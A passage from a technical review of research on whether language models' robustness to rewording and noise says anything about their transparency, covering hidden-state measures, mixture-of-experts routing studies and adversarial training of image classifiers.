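The flip rates need replication. Since a flip requires a correct original answer, Mistral's 63.1% flip rate means it solved at least 63.1% of the original problems in that group. *Program-of-Thought Reveals LLM Abstraction Ceilings* (Zhou, Bardoliya and colleagues, 2026) reports about 62% accuracy for a Mistral-7B model on GSM8K with step-by-step prompting. Unless Han and colleagues' problems were easier, almost every correct answer changed when "$5" became "5 dollars". This is surprising enough that it's worth checking for a formatting or scoring error.

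Zhang and Guo studied language-model agents that work through a task in written steps. They altered 1,530 questions in five ways that should leave the correct answer unchanged, producing about 11,150 variants. Paraphrases and synonyms changed the words that carry the meaning, while the other three alterations reordered sentences, changed the layout or added an irrelevant sentence. The tests covered 68 configurations, most of them different combinations of ten models, three benchmarks and two agent designs.

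When the edits were matched for edit distance, rewording changed answers 19.69 percentage points more often than presentation changes did, and the gap was positive in 64 of the 68 configurations. Three other ways of matching edit size gave gaps of about 19 to 21 points. If answers depended only on meaning, neither kind of edit would affect them, and the gap would be close to zero.

However, the average gap differed greatly between model families. It was 11.10 points in the 48 configurations without a Qwen model, which implies about 40 points in the 20 with one. A small Qwen model also wrote the standard paraphrases and synonyms. When Zhang and Guo used a generator from another family in eight configurations, the new gaps correlated only weakly with the old ones (0.34).

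Their follow-up tests were less favourable than the headline result. On Qwen2.5-14B, a model they had held out, the gap averaged only 1.08 points in the four configurations where they expected a clear one. When a second AI judge re-scored a sample of results, its scores agreed only moderately with the first judge's, and the gap was positive in 20 of 36 configurations. An earlier version of the paper, *When Do LLM Agents Treat Surface Noise Differently from Semantic Noise?*, also reports that the gap loses statistical significance under stricter assumptions about how the results cluster. The direction of the effect is fairly well supported for the models in the main study, but the headline gap of 19.69 points is a poor guide to how large the gap will be in another model.

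In the held-out model, rewording affected the written steps more clearly than the answers. The agent's first action usually stayed the same, but from the second step onwards its written thoughts resembled the originals less after rewording than after presentation changes. Some of this difference is probably trivial, since an agent that repeats words from a reworded question will write different text even if it solves the problem in the same way. Hidden states give a more direct view of how the model solves the problem.

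### Answers that hold while hidden states move

Wani and colleagues compared the hidden states of a small vision-language model, Qwen3-VL-2B, before and after a perturbation. They measured the change with cosine distance, which is zero when two vectors point in the same direction and grows with the angle between them. At the last token before the answer to a multiple-choice question, shifting the image sideways moved the hidden state by 0.005 on average, and adding text to the image moved it by 0.082.

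These averages include trials in which the answer changed, but those trials are unlikely to explain the difference. The added text changed the answer in only 19.2% of trials. If the hidden states in the other 80.8% had moved no further than they did for a sideways shift, the trials with changed answers would need an average distance of about 0.41 to produce the overall average. More likely, the states moved considerably in many trials where the answer stayed the same.

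To judge how far the states had moved, Wani and colleagues measured the distance between unrelated images. When the model wrote its answer freely, a sideways shift moved the representation of the answer by 4.1% of that distance, rotation by 8.8% and added text by 77.7%. The figure for added text varied greatly between trials and partly reflects differences in the wording of the answers, so Wani and colleagues base their conclusions mainly on measurements that free wording cannot affect.

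A hidden state can change even when the reasoning is stable. A model that reads the text added to the image will represent it somewhere, even if it correctly ignores the instruction. This changes the hidden state, but the part of the computation that produces the answer may stay the same.

Chan and colleagues compared whole layers of hidden states in language models, using a measure called centered kernel alignment (CKA). Let *A* be a table of hidden states for the clean text, with one row per token and one column per dimension, and let *B* be the same table for the altered text. After subtracting the mean from each column,

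CKA(*A*, *B*) = ‖*A*ᵀ*B*‖² / (‖*A*ᵀ*A*‖ × ‖*B*ᵀ*B*‖),

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. CKA is 1 if the tokens have the same pattern of similarities to each other in both tables, even if one table is a rotated or rescaled version of the other. It is near 0 if the patterns are unrelated.

If each table has a single column, CKA is the squared correlation between the two columns. Suppose three tokens have the values (−1, 0, 1) in the clean text. If the altered text doubles them to (−2, 0, 2), CKA is still 1. If it swaps the first two, giving (0, −1, 1), CKA falls to 0.25, even though the set of values is the same.

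The swap illustrates a problem with using CKA on typos. A misspelt word may split into more tokens and push every later word into a different row, so CKA falls even if the model represents each of those words as before. Chan and colleagues warn that this affects four of their six perturbations: random characters, typos, random words and synonyms. Only random token replacement and shuffling are certain to keep the number of tokens the same.

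They applied the six perturbations to 300 Wikipedia passages and measured the outputs of four GPT-2 and two Qwen2.5 models. For the GPT-2 models, they also measured CKA at each layer. Typos and random characters reduced CKA the most, as expected given the alignment problem, while shuffling left it comparatively high.

Whether two perturbations count as equally disruptive also depends on the measure of the output. In GPT-2, replacing 30% of the tokens at random changed the generated text by 0.577 on a scale from 0 to 1, and replacing 30% of the words changed it by 0.569. But the average negative log-likelihood, which is higher when a model assigns the text a lower probability, rose from 3.9 to 8.6 for tokens and only to 7.4 for words.

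Hu and colleagues explain how a large internal change can leave an answer intact while a smaller one reverses it. A hidden state might consist of two numbers, with the model choosing option B if the first is positive and option C if it is negative. A rewrite of the input that moves the state from (2, 0) to (−1, 0) changes the answer from B to C. Another rewrite might move the state from (2, 0) to (2, 10), more than three times as far, without changing the answer, because the choice does not depend on the second number.

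Hu and colleagues tested this account on 500 multiple-choice questions, each rewritten in six ways. Qwen3-32B answered 399 of the originals correctly, and 193 of the 2,394 rewrites of those questions led to wrong answers. They could predict these failures well from the margin by which the original answer had won, how far the rewrite had moved the hidden state at one layer, and how much that difference grew or shrank by a later layer. Given one rewrite that caused a failure and one that did not, the prediction ranked the failure as riskier about 95% of the time. In an earlier analysis, the figure was 87% using the margin alone. So an answer may survive a rewrite mainly because it had won by a wide margin, even if the rewrite disturbed the hidden state.

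Hu and colleagues also presented rewritten questions with the answer options in four orders. Of the 32 rewrites that caused failures, 28 did so in only one order and none did so in all four. Testing only one order would have made many of these rewrites look harmless.

### Unreadable text and repeated mistakes

Some models can handle far more noise than people can. Shuffling the letters in every word might turn "The firm closed its overseas offices" into "Teh mrif slecdo tis vsereaos fcoiesf". In *Unnatural Error Correction* (2023), GPT-4 restored sentences like this almost perfectly, reducing their edit distance from the originals by 95%. *Understanding the Ability of LLMs to Handle Character-Level Perturbation* (Zhuo, Ning and colleagues, 2025) found that many newer models still perform notably well when nearly every word is scrambled, or when the text contains several times as many invisible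 characters as visible ones.

This robustness is impressive, but it makes stability a weaker sign of transparency. If a model answers correctly from text that people can barely read, its stability gives no reason to think that people could follow how it processes the text. The computation also can't be the same throughout for scrambled and normal text, because scrambling breaks familiar words into unusual tokens. The first layer therefore receives very different vectors, and the model has to recover the words or otherwise compensate. Zhuo and colleagues investigate explicit and implicit ways models do this.

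Models can also be consistent because they repeat the same mistake. Zhou and colleagues trained two models to solve GSM8K problems by writing short computer programs, a method called program-of-thought. They then changed the numbers in each problem, which usually changes the correct answer but should leave the structure of the correct program the same. This tests whether a model's method is stable.

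Training made the models' results more consistent across versions of the same problem. For Llama-3.1-8B, the number of problems where it solved the original but failed at least one variant fell from 431 to about 212, and the number where it failed the original but solved at least one variant fell from 167 to 87. But its accuracy gap between originals and variants narrowed only from 14.4 to 13.7 points. Zhou and colleagues write that the models "learn to fail the same way". Failures became concentrated in fewer problems, and the model tended to get more versions of each one wrong.

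The models often left out rounding steps, even though the training programs included them. For example, if a problem asks for the minimum number of books, a program that outputs 3.2 instead of 4 will often fail in the same way when the numbers change.

Two details qualify this result. Training raised Llama's accuracy by about five points on both the originals and the variants, so it did more than make errors consistent. The answer key is also wrong for about 8% of the altered GSM8K problems, so a model that uses a correct method can be marked wrong. Zhou and colleagues report that removing these problems changes the accuracy gaps only modestly.

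Rosenfeld and colleagues found that stable answers are much more likely to be correct. Stability can be a useful sign of correctness across the questions that one model answers, even if training a model to be more consistent also makes some of its errors more consistent. But stability doesn't show which method the model used in either case.

### How far these tests take the inference

Tests that record only answers can show the first step of the inference, that answers are stable, but only for the input changes and the definition of a flip that the experimenter chose. Hidden-state measurements provide evidence about the second step, that the process is stable, but they don't settle it. A hidden state can change without affecting the computation that matters, and CKA can fall merely because the tokens no longer line up.

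These measurements also do not show that the process follows the input's meaning. *How Language Models Compress and Compare* (2026) reports that rewrites that kept the meaning changed hidden states strongly, sometimes more than edits that changed the meaning. Both kinds of edit also changed the wording, so the experiment could not isolate the effect of meaning.

Failed robustness tests are more informative than passed ones about how a model reaches its answer. If changing "$5" to "5 dollars" really changes the answer, the answer depends on something other than meaning. An unchanged answer could mean that the model used the meaning, favored that answer by too wide a margin for the change to matter, or made the same mistake twice.

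## Measuring which experts a model uses

In a mixture-of-experts (MoE) model, researchers can check whether perturbing an input changes which experts the model uses, as well as its answers and hidden states. But using the same experts is weak evidence that routing depends on meaning, because the router's design makes it likely to choose the same experts whenever hidden states are similar.

### Why similar hidden states get similar experts

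Because the router's scores *Ph* are a linear function of the hidden state *h*, the scores of two tokens differ by *P*(*h*₁ − *h*₂). Write ‖*v*‖ for the length of a vector *v*, and ‖*P*‖ for the largest factor by which *P* can lengthen any vector. Then

‖*Ph*₁ − *Ph*₂‖ ≤ ‖*P*‖ × ‖*h*₁ − *h*₂‖.

In the made-up example with four experts, the hidden states for "overseas" and "foreign" were (2.0, 1.0) and (1.8, 1.3), which are 0.36 apart. The router can lengthen a vector by a factor of at most 1.59, so its lists of scores for the two words can be at most 0.57 apart. They are actually 0.45 apart.

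This bound is loose if *P* strongly amplifies directions in which the hidden states don't vary. Suppose a router multiplies the first number in a hidden state by 10 and the second by 1, but the first number is zero for every token. The bound allows the scores to differ by up to ten times as much as the hidden states do, but the scores actually differ by the same amount as the hidden states.

Wang and colleagues prove a bound, their Proposition 1, that takes the data into account. They collect the hidden states of many tokens and find the *r* directions that account for most of their size. If Π*ᵣ* is the operation that keeps only those directions and *I* leaves a vector unchanged, then

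‖*Ph*₁ − *Ph*₂‖ ≤ ‖*P*Π*ᵣ*‖ × ‖Π*ᵣ*(*h*₁ − *h*₂)‖ + ‖*P*(*I* − Π*ᵣ*)(*h*₁ − *h*₂)‖.

The proof splits *h*₁ − *h*₂ into a part inside the main directions and a part outside them, and applies the simple bound to the inside part. In the example with the unused first number, *r* = 1 is enough. The factor drops from 10 to 1 and the last term is zero.

The new bound is sharper only when the last term is small. In DeepSeek-V2-Lite, this term was negligible with 1,200 of 2,048 directions, but the gain was modest because the trained router already responded mostly to the main directions. The actual score differences were far below both bounds.

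Both bounds hold in only one direction. Wang and colleagues compared pairs of tokens from 16 web texts in the middle layer of each of five models. Pairs with similar hidden states had similar scores, but so did some pairs with different hidden states. In their abstract, they call similar hidden states "both necessary and sufficient" to explain similar expert use, but these results support only "sufficient".

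If two synonyms have similar hidden states at some layer, we should expect similar routing there, whether or not anyone can interpret the experts. The simple bound holds even for a router with random weights. Stable routing is mainly evidence that the hidden states are similar, and researchers can measure that similarity directly.

Similar scores can still lead to different experts when the scores at the cut-off are nearly tied. As with the top expert, the set of *k* selected experts can change only when the *k*th score leads the next one by less than twice the largest movement in any score. For "overseas", with *k* = 2, expert C had the second-highest score, 1.90, and expert B had the third-highest, 1.00. The lead of 0.90 is more than twice the largest movement, 0.30, so the selected pair could not change. If B had scored 1.75, the same movements would have lifted it above A and into the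 pair.

Near-ties seem to be common in real models. When Wang and colleagues kept only 1,200 of the 2,048 directions in the hidden states, the top-ranked expert usually stayed the same, but the sixth-ranked expert changed for more than 40% of tokens. Some of these changes may just be selected experts swapping ranks. Still, a study that records only the top expert will tend to report more stable routes than one that records every selected expert.

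### Noise resistance without readable experts

In Sun and colleagues' linear model, an MoE resists noise because most of its experts are inactive, whether or not anyone can interpret them. The features come in blocks, one per expert. Each example uses only one block, and the features in the others are zero until noise is added to every feature. A dense model reads all the blocks, including those that contain only noise, while a sparse model with the same total number of parameters reads only the relevant one.

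Suppose that each block has one feature with variance *s*², the noise has variance σ², and a share *p* of the examples uses a given block. To minimise their errors, the models should shrink the true weight for that block by these factors:

- dense: *ps*² / (*ps*² + σ²)
- sparse: *s*² / (*s*² + σ²)

With four equally common blocks, *s*² = 1 and σ² = 0.25, the factors are 0.5 and 0.8. If all the true weights are 1, the average squared error is 0.5 for the dense model and 0.2 for the sparse one. The dense model does worse because three of the four features it reads in each example contain only noise.

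The analysis assumes that the router always picks the right block, which Sun and colleagues justify for cases where the signal is strong compared with the noise. It therefore explains why an MoE's output might change little under noise when its route stays the same, but not why the route would stay the same.

### Evidence that routes follow meaning

Several studies have found that routes reflect meaning to some extent. Olson, Ratzlaff and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Semantic Routing in Large Mixture-of-Expert Models*, ran two tests on six models from the DeepSeek, Mixtral and Llama 4 families. The first used the same word in different senses, such as "carry" in "you must carry your camping gear" and "sound carries well over water". The second replaced one word in a sentence, changing a "glorious" show to a "splendid" one, which means the same here, or a "notable" one, which does not. In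 both tests they asked the model to define the word in context and recorded which experts it used.

They corrected the overlap between two sets of experts for chance. If a router picks *k* of *N* experts and two tokens share *o* of them, the score is

(*o*/*k* − *k*/*N*) / (1 − *k*/*N*).

A score of 1 means two tokens use the same experts, and 0 means their experts overlap no more than expected from random picks. Mixtral routes each token to two of eight experts, so two tokens that share one expert score (0.5 − 0.25) / 0.75, or 0.33.

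All six models had more overlap when the meaning matched, and the difference was statistically significant in both tests (p < 0.001). It was largest in the middle layers and generally grew with model size. However, the average differences were only a few hundredths, and with 1,000 sentence pairs in the word-sense test, even a small difference can be statistically significant. A good synonym may also resemble the original word in grammar or frequency, so meaning may not explain the whole difference.

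In *Understanding Multilingualism in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs*, Chen, Cai and colleagues (2026) compared routing across languages in Qwen3-30B-A3B. For each language, they counted how often the router chose each expert on a reading benchmark whose subject matter varies little between languages. They then scored each pair of languages by how closely these frequencies matched.

Related languages such as Russian and Ukrainian used experts at more similar frequencies than distant languages did, which suggests that routing doesn't depend only on meaning. Chinese and Japanese also had similar frequencies. They belong to different families but share many characters, so routing probably reflects writing systems as well. Frequencies were most similar across languages in the middle layers, where disabling the experts used mainly by one language also did little harm. This suggests that routing there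 depends less on surface form.

But two languages can use each expert with the same frequency and still send equivalent words to different experts. Suppose a router sends English nouns to expert A and English verbs to expert B, but does the opposite in Chinese. If nouns and verbs are equally common, both languages use each expert half the time, even though no noun or verb goes to the same expert as its translation.

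Ye and colleagues avoided this problem by following individual tokens, such as those in their group of words for "overseas" in English and Chinese. They also traced 500 colons through the 48 layers of Qwen3-30B-A3B. Colons in Python type annotations, before lists and in clock times took visibly different paths although the token was identical, so the routing could not have depended only on the token's identity.

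Ye and colleagues found that six models encoded language, token identity and position mostly in the part of the hidden state that does not affect the router's scores, especially in the middle layers. In Wang and colleagues' account, similar hidden states must get similar scores. Ye and colleagues' finding adds that the router's weights determine which differences between hidden states affect the route.

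Ye and colleagues compared the part of gpt-oss-20b's hidden state that the router can read with the part it cannot. For each part, and for the full hidden state, they sorted tokens into 32 clusters at each of nine middle layers and grouped tokens that had the same sequence of clusters. A sample of ten tokens from a group contained on average 4.3 distinct tokens for the router-visible part, 1.1 for the part the router cannot read and 1.4 for the full hidden state. An automated check rated at least 95% of the groups as interpretable in all three cases, but the router-visible groups stood out because they combined different words with a similar function.

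This comparison used artificial clusters rather than the experts the router selected. It also lacked a useful control, which would be to cluster on 32 randomly chosen directions. The router in gpt-oss-20b depends on at most 32 of the 2,880 directions in a hidden state, so this control would show how much of the variety comes just from discarding information.

### Routes that resist interpretation

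Wang and colleagues found several cases where routes are hard to explain by meaning. In one experiment, they used 60 models' solutions to 30 competition maths problems. They describe the result as expert overlap "between different models", but expert 5 in one model has no counterpart in another, so the comparison only makes sense if a single MoE processed the solutions. They repeated the experiment with three MoEs.

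For each solution, the researchers found the smallest set of experts that handled 80% of the routing. To compare two solutions, they divided the number of experts in both sets by the number in at least one. Solutions to the same problem by different models overlapped by about 60%, roughly the same as solutions to different problems by the same model. Two solutions to the same problem by the same model overlapped far more. The model that wrote a solution therefore affected expert use about as much as the problem did.

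This is weaker evidence against meaningful routes than it may seem, because two models can solve the same problem by different methods. The 60% figure is also not corrected for chance. Two random sets that each contained three quarters of the experts would overlap by about 60%. The comparison between conditions is still informative, but the figure alone does not show how similar the routes were.

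The experts that a model uses to read a prompt may also be weak predictors of the experts it uses to write its answer. Wang and colleagues tested the model Ling-mini on pairs of related prompts, such as requests to explain the same concept in plain and in mathematical language. The model used almost the same experts to read both prompts in a pair. Once it started writing, its choice of experts stayed similar for some pairs and diverged sharply for others, and the experts used during reading did not predict which pairs would diverge. A perturbation study that records expert use only while the model reads the prompt could therefore miss changes as it writes the answer.

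In its late layers, gpt-oss-20b used nearly the same experts for two unrelated prompts, a difficult exam question and a passage about the history of Wimbledon. To test how general this was, Wang and colleagues used a single handwritten paragraph to find the 12 most-used of the 32 experts, then removed the other 20 from the last two layers. The average negative log-likelihood rose by less than 10% on prompts about four topics, but it rose much more when the text included the model's answers, so the removed experts did matter for writing answers.

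Wang and colleagues suggest that the late layers are preparing the model's output, and that gpt-oss-20b starts its answers with the same markers whatever the question. The effect weakened when they removed the standard formatting around the prompt, and they did not see a comparable collapse in ERNIE-4.5, which does not write out its reasoning before answering. If they are right, the stable routes reflect a shared answer format.

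*RouterInterp* provides evidence that individual experts don't specialise in one subject. The researchers sorted short descriptions of each expert's 20 most predictive SAE features into about 50 groups by meaning. If an expert had a single subject, its features would all fall into one group, while 20 randomly assigned features would fall into about 16.6. On average, an expert's features fell into 11.3 groups for gpt-oss-20b and 10.8 for OLMoE-1B-7B, which is closer to random than to a single subject.

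These averages come from one deep layer in each model and depend on the number of groups and on giving every expert 20 features. Still, there is good reason to expect experts to cover several subjects, since a model handles far more topics than it has experts per layer, and *RouterInterp* argues that unrelated topics can share an expert with little interference because they rarely occur together.

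Load balancing may have a similar effect. Developers usually penalise uneven use of experts during training. If a small training batch covers only a few subjects, the penalty encourages the router to spread each subject over many experts.

Experts may still be easier to interpret than an ordinary feed-forward network. Herbst, Lee and Wermter (2026), in *The Expert Strikes Back*, compared the two by testing how well a few neurons can identify a concept. Neurons in experts responded to fewer unrelated concepts than neurons in ordinary networks, and the gap widened as models used a smaller share of their experts. This is compatible with *RouterInterp*, because an expert can cover many subjects while its individual neurons are more specialised than those in an ordinary network.

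### Single experts and whole paths

Much of the disagreement arises because *RouterInterp* examines single experts, while Ye and colleagues examine sequences of experts. Suppose expert A in one layer handles tokens about weather and sport, and expert B in the next layer handles tokens about weather and law. Neither expert handles only one subject, but a token that passes through both is probably about weather.

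Paths can narrow down meaning in this way only if the layers sort tokens differently, and Ye and colleagues found that they do. A classifier given only the router-visible part of the hidden state predicted the current layer's top expert about 99% of the time, but the next layer's only about 35%.

Paths also have the advantage of being numerous, which has little to do with what the router has learned. With 32 experts and nine layers, there are about 35 trillion possible paths for Ye and colleagues' 10 million tokens, counting only the top expert in each layer. Two tokens that share a path have the same top expert in all nine layers, so it is not surprising that they have something in common. Ye and colleagues say the groups they show are typical of thousands, but for exact paths they give examples rather than a measured rate of coherence.

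Paths are also less stable than single experts because they record more detail. Suppose that replacing a word with a synonym leaves the top expert in each layer unchanged with probability 0.9, and that the layers are independent. Across nine layers, the same router would have a route consistency of 90% when measured by single experts, but only 0.9⁹, or about 39%, when measured by whole paths. A researcher who uses the stability of single experts to support a claim about meaningful paths is mixing two different measurements.

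Paths don't account for all of Wang and colleagues' results. Ye and colleagues studied the middle layers of gpt-oss-20b, and prompts collapsed onto the same experts in its late layers, so those two findings are compatible. But the 60% overlap between maths solutions was similar at every depth. Wang and colleagues measured how often each solution used each expert, not the paths of individual tokens, so their result doesn't show whether tokens with the same function took the same path in different solutions.

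Routes can also carry a lot of information without being easy to interpret. Wang and colleagues cite security research which found that routes can leak the contents of a user's query, and a program may be able to recover that text even if no person can explain what the experts do.

### A router designed to be inspected

One response to these difficulties is to design a router whose choices are easier to inspect. *Cosine-Similarity Routing with Semantic Anchors for Interpretable Mixture-of-Experts Language Models* (Ternovtsii and Bilak, 2026) gives each expert a learned vector called an anchor. The router scores each expert by the cosine of the angle between that expert's anchor and the token's hidden state, multiplied by a learned constant. An ordinary router also compares the hidden state with one vector per expert, a row of *P*, but its scores depend on the vectors' lengths as well as the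 angle.

Ternovtsii and Bilak trained small four-layer models with each kind of router, using the same settings and three random seeds. They used a separate language model to measure, in two slightly different ways, how similar each expert's top 20 tokens were to one another. The table gives the average and standard deviation across seeds. A higher average means more similar tokens.

| Training schedule | Measure | Ordinary router | Anchor router |
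|---|---|---|---|
| One expert per token, then four | Internal cohesion | 0.250 ± 0.011 | 0.232 ± 0.004 |
| One expert per token, then four | External purity | 0.361 ± 0.009 | 0.362 ± 0.001 |
| Two experts per token, then four | Internal cohesion | 0.240 ± 0.007 | 0.219 ± 0.003 |
| Two experts per token, then four | External purity | 0.325 ± 0.005 | 0.326 ± 0.002 |

With anchors, specialisation varied less across seeds, but the experts were no more coherent. Three language models also rated nearly all the experts from one seed on a ten-point scale. They scored the anchor model 0.12 to 0.18 points higher, but the difference was not statistically significant. Three seeds give only a rough estimate of variation. Internal cohesion explained less than 2% of the variation in the language models' ratings, so it may not measure what people would call coherence.

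Ternovtsii and Bilak conclude that the training method drives specialisation, while anchors make routing decisions easier to trace. In their example sentence, about a film released in December 1995, the first layer sent "film" to an expert that often handled "film" and "movie", and "December" to one that often handled month names. But it sent "reviews" to an expert whose top tokens were a hyphen, "und" and a percent sign. The similarity score shows which anchor is closest to "reviews", but not what that anchor represents.

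The three judges classified 44–54% of the experts as specialising in form, such as punctuation, suffixes and function words, and 18–37% as specialising in topics. This matters for synonym tests because a synonym usually has the same grammatical role as the original word, so a router that follows grammar can pass the test.

### Why consistency needs sensitivity

Like a router that always picks the same experts, a hash router can be perfectly consistent without following meaning. It assigns each token to an expert by a fixed rule that depends only on the token's identity. Because the rule ignores the embedding, embedding noise cannot change the route.

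The table compares three routers: one that sends every token to the same expert, a hash router, and an ideal router that has a separate expert for each meaning. The hash router sends each token to one of 64 experts and spreads tokens evenly among them, so two different tokens share an expert by chance 1/64 of the time, or about 1.6%.

| Router | Same route under embedding noise | Same route for a synonym | Different route for a word with another meaning | Different route for the same word in another sense |
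|---|---|---|---|---|
| One expert for everything | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Hash of the token | 100% | 1.6% | 98.4% | 0% |
| One expert per meaning | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

All three routers are perfectly consistent under embedding noise, so that test cannot distinguish them. The hash router scores 98.4% on one sensitivity test, but only because it sends almost any two different words to different experts. A high sensitivity score can therefore be as misleading as a high consistency score.

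It helps to consider the two scores together. Suppose a router changes its route with probability *q* for any edit, whether or not the edit changes the meaning. Its consistency is 1 − *q* and its sensitivity is *q*, so they always add up to 1. The amount by which they exceed 1 is

consistency + sensitivity − 1,

which equals the rate of route changes when the meaning changes minus the rate when it stays the same. This quantity is zero for the single-expert router and, on single-word replacements, for the hash router.

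A router with 95% consistency and 10% sensitivity scores 0.05. One with 70% consistency and 60% sensitivity scores 0.30, so it distinguishes changes in meaning better, even though its routes are less stable. The comparison is fair only if both kinds of edit are equally large. Olson and colleagues' substitution test nearly meets this condition because both edits replace one word in the same sentence. The difference in overlap they measured is a graded version of the same score, and it averaged only a few hundredths.

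Their averages cover all layers and may hide stronger effects in some of them. Counting every expert equally can also hide an effect. Wang and colleagues review several studies that found that most of the routing goes to a small group of experts in every subject. Including these experts raises measured consistency and lowers measured sensitivity, even if the other experts respond strongly to meaning. Some models also have shared experts that process every token, so counting them adds agreement unrelated to the router.

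A model can use its experts evenly without routing by meaning. Load balancing makes a router less likely to send everything to one expert, and Wang and colleagues show in a simplified model that it pushes the router to ignore what all hidden states have in common. But a hash router can also be perfectly balanced. Good performance doesn't require meaningful routes either, since Olson and colleagues cite studies in which models with random routing performed about as well as those with learned routing.

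A randomly weighted router would be a useful control. Researchers could keep a model's hidden states, replace *P* with random numbers and recalculate which experts each token would get. If consistency and sensitivity stayed the same, the hidden states would explain the result, and there would be no reason to think that training made the router select experts by meaning.

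## Training models to be robust and then inspecting them

The tests described so far perturb the inputs of trained models. Researchers can also train one model to resist perturbations and another in the ordinary way, then compare their internals. These comparisons provide the strongest evidence for a link between robustness and transparency, because the two models can share an architecture and data and differ only in how they were trained.

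Many experiments support the claim that robust training changes a model's internal representations. There is also good evidence from image classifiers, and early evidence from one small language model, that robust training can make some analyses of a model easier. These two claims together do not imply that a model with a high robustness score is transparent, and some results from the language model are evidence against that conclusion.

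### Training against an attacker

Ordinary training adjusts a model's parameters θ to minimise its average loss *L*, a number that measures how wrong its outputs are. Adversarial training minimises the loss on the worst perturbed version of each example:

min over θ of the average of [ max over δ in Δ of *L*(*x* + δ, *y*; θ) ].

Here *x* is an input, *y* is its correct answer, and Δ is the set of perturbations the attacker may use. For images, Δ usually contains every change to the pixels that is smaller than some size ε. Training alternates between running an attack algorithm, which searches for the δ that raises the loss most, and updating θ to lower the loss on *x* + δ.

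Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, invented a simple task that shows how training for robustness can change what a model learns. The model has to tell two classes apart. It is given one strong feature, which is +1 or −1 and indicates the right class 95% of the time, and many weak features, each only slightly correlated with the right class.

Suppose there are 10,000 weak features, each with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean of 0.03 in the direction of the right class. Their average has a standard deviation of 0.01, so its sign is right about 99.9% of the time. An attacker who shifts every weak feature by 0.06 towards the wrong class moves the mean to −0.03, and the sign is then right only about 0.1% of the time. The same shift hardly affects the strong feature. Ordinary training therefore produces a classifier that relies on the 10,000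 weak features, while adversarial training produces one that relies on the strong feature and is only 95% accurate.

Robust training makes the model far more transparent in this task, since one sentence describes the robust classifier completely. This is partly because the task has only one strong feature. If a task had thousands of strong features of unequal reliability, a robust classifier could be as hard to follow as the vote with 5,001 irregular weights.

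### Gradients that people can recognise

Tsipras and colleagues also studied real image classifiers, trained on handwritten digits, small colour photographs and a subset of the ImageNet photo collection. For each image, they computed the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, which measures how fast the loss changes as each pixel changes. When displayed as pictures, the gradients of ordinary networks looked like noise, while those of adversarially trained networks followed edges and other features that people find meaningful. Researchers now call gradients that follow such features perceptually aligned.

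When Tsipras and colleagues made large changes to an image, step by step, to increase a robust model's loss, the result often looked like a member of another class. The same procedure on an ordinary model produced what looked like a noisy copy of the original.

They explain this by shared invariance. People ignore tiny changes to pixels, so a model that learns to ignore them too should rely on features closer to those that people use. This explanation is plausible, but the evidence in the main text is a set of pictures that the researchers themselves inspected, and they call these experiments "only exploratory".

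Model metamers offer a more direct comparison with human vision. A metamer is an artificial image that produces nearly the same internal values in a model as some natural image. Experimenters can show metamers to people and ask what they depict. If people can't recognise them, the model treats images that look different to people as equivalent. Recognisable metamers would be evidence that a model and people ignore similar differences between images, but not that people can follow how the model reaches its answer.

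A gradient can also look meaningful without describing the model well. Kim, Seo and Jeon (2019), in *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability*, point to two older methods that produce sharp pictures of what a network supposedly relies on. Later work showed that these methods partly reconstruct the input image, whatever the network's decision. Kim and colleagues tested plausibility (whether a gradient looks meaningful) separately from faithfulness (whether it describes the model well).

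To study how gradients look, researchers trained a generative model to estimate how far an image lies from the set of realistic images. Attacks on robust networks produced images that stayed closer to this set than attacks on ordinary networks did. Since an attack follows the gradient, this helps explain why the gradients of robust networks look less like noise.

To study faithfulness, they used the gradient to rank the pixels in each image by importance. They replaced between 10% and 90% of the pixels with a constant value, starting with the most important, and trained new networks on the altered images. If the ranking is good, accuracy should fall further than it does when random pixels are removed. They also tried removing the least important pixels first, in which case a good ranking should preserve accuracy.

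Rankings from networks trained against stronger attacks generally did better on both tests. The exception was the plain gradient of networks trained against attacks limited by total squared size, in the test that removed the least important pixels. Kim and colleagues conclude that adversarial training makes gradients reflect a network's internal representation more accurately. They also found that the networks with better gradients were usually less accurate.

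This is better evidence than pictures, but it is indirect. The accuracy scores come from new networks, so they measure how much information about the class the highlighted pixels contain. An edge detector, which has no access to the original network, might also rank pixels well by this standard. The tests therefore cannot fully distinguish a gradient that shows what the original network used from one that marks generally informative parts of the image.

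Training networks to have interpretable gradients also seems to make them more robust. In *An Empirical Study on the Relation between Network Interpretability and Adversarial Robustness*, Noack, Ahern and colleagues (2019) trained networks to have small gradients that pointed in the same direction as a set of interpretable target gradients. This improved robustness more than a standard penalty on gradient size did.

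However, the target gradients came from adversarially trained models, so the new networks may have copied some of those models' robustness. Noack and colleagues argue that copying is not the whole explanation, because smoothing the targets to make them more readable improved robustness further. Their result supports a link between robustness and readable gradients, which is narrower than a link between robustness and transparency, because a gradient describes how the loss responds to small changes in one input but not the steps the model takes to compute its output.

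### Fewer features in the same space

Superposition may explain the link. In superposition, a layer represents more features than it has neurons by assigning them overlapping directions. This works well when few features are active at once, but activating one feature also slightly activates others, an effect called interference. Superposition also makes networks harder to interpret, because a single neuron can respond to several unrelated things.

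Interference may also make networks vulnerable to attack. Suppose a target feature overlaps with 100 others, and activating any of them by 0.1 changes the target by 0.005. If random noise moves each of the 100 up or down by 0.1, most of the effects cancel, and the target typically changes by about 0.05. An attacker can choose the direction of every change so that the effects add up to 0.5. If superposition makes networks both vulnerable and hard to interpret, training that reduces it should make them more robust and easier to interpret.

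*Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) first reported that small networks became more vulnerable to adversarial attacks as they represented more features per dimension. The researchers hesitated to say how much of this vulnerability superposition explains in practice, because good explanations that don't involve it already existed.

Gorton and Lewis (2025) made the case much stronger in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*. They trained toy networks to compress 100 features into 20 hidden units and then reconstruct them. Making the features active less often increased superposition and generally made the networks more vulnerable. Adversarial training on the same data reduced superposition. In one pair of networks they examined closely, the average interference between features was about twice as large in the ordinary network as in the robust one.

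They then examined versions of ResNet18, an image classifier, trained on ImageNet against attacks of different strengths. Nobody can count the true features of such a network, so they trained sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on its internal values and used reconstruction error as a proxy for superposition. With the same number of active SAE features, the SAEs reconstructed more robust networks more accurately. Attacks also activated more SAE features. In the deepest layer tested, a strong attack raised the average number of active features from about 126 to 351, as expected if attacks work by nudging many overlapping features at once.

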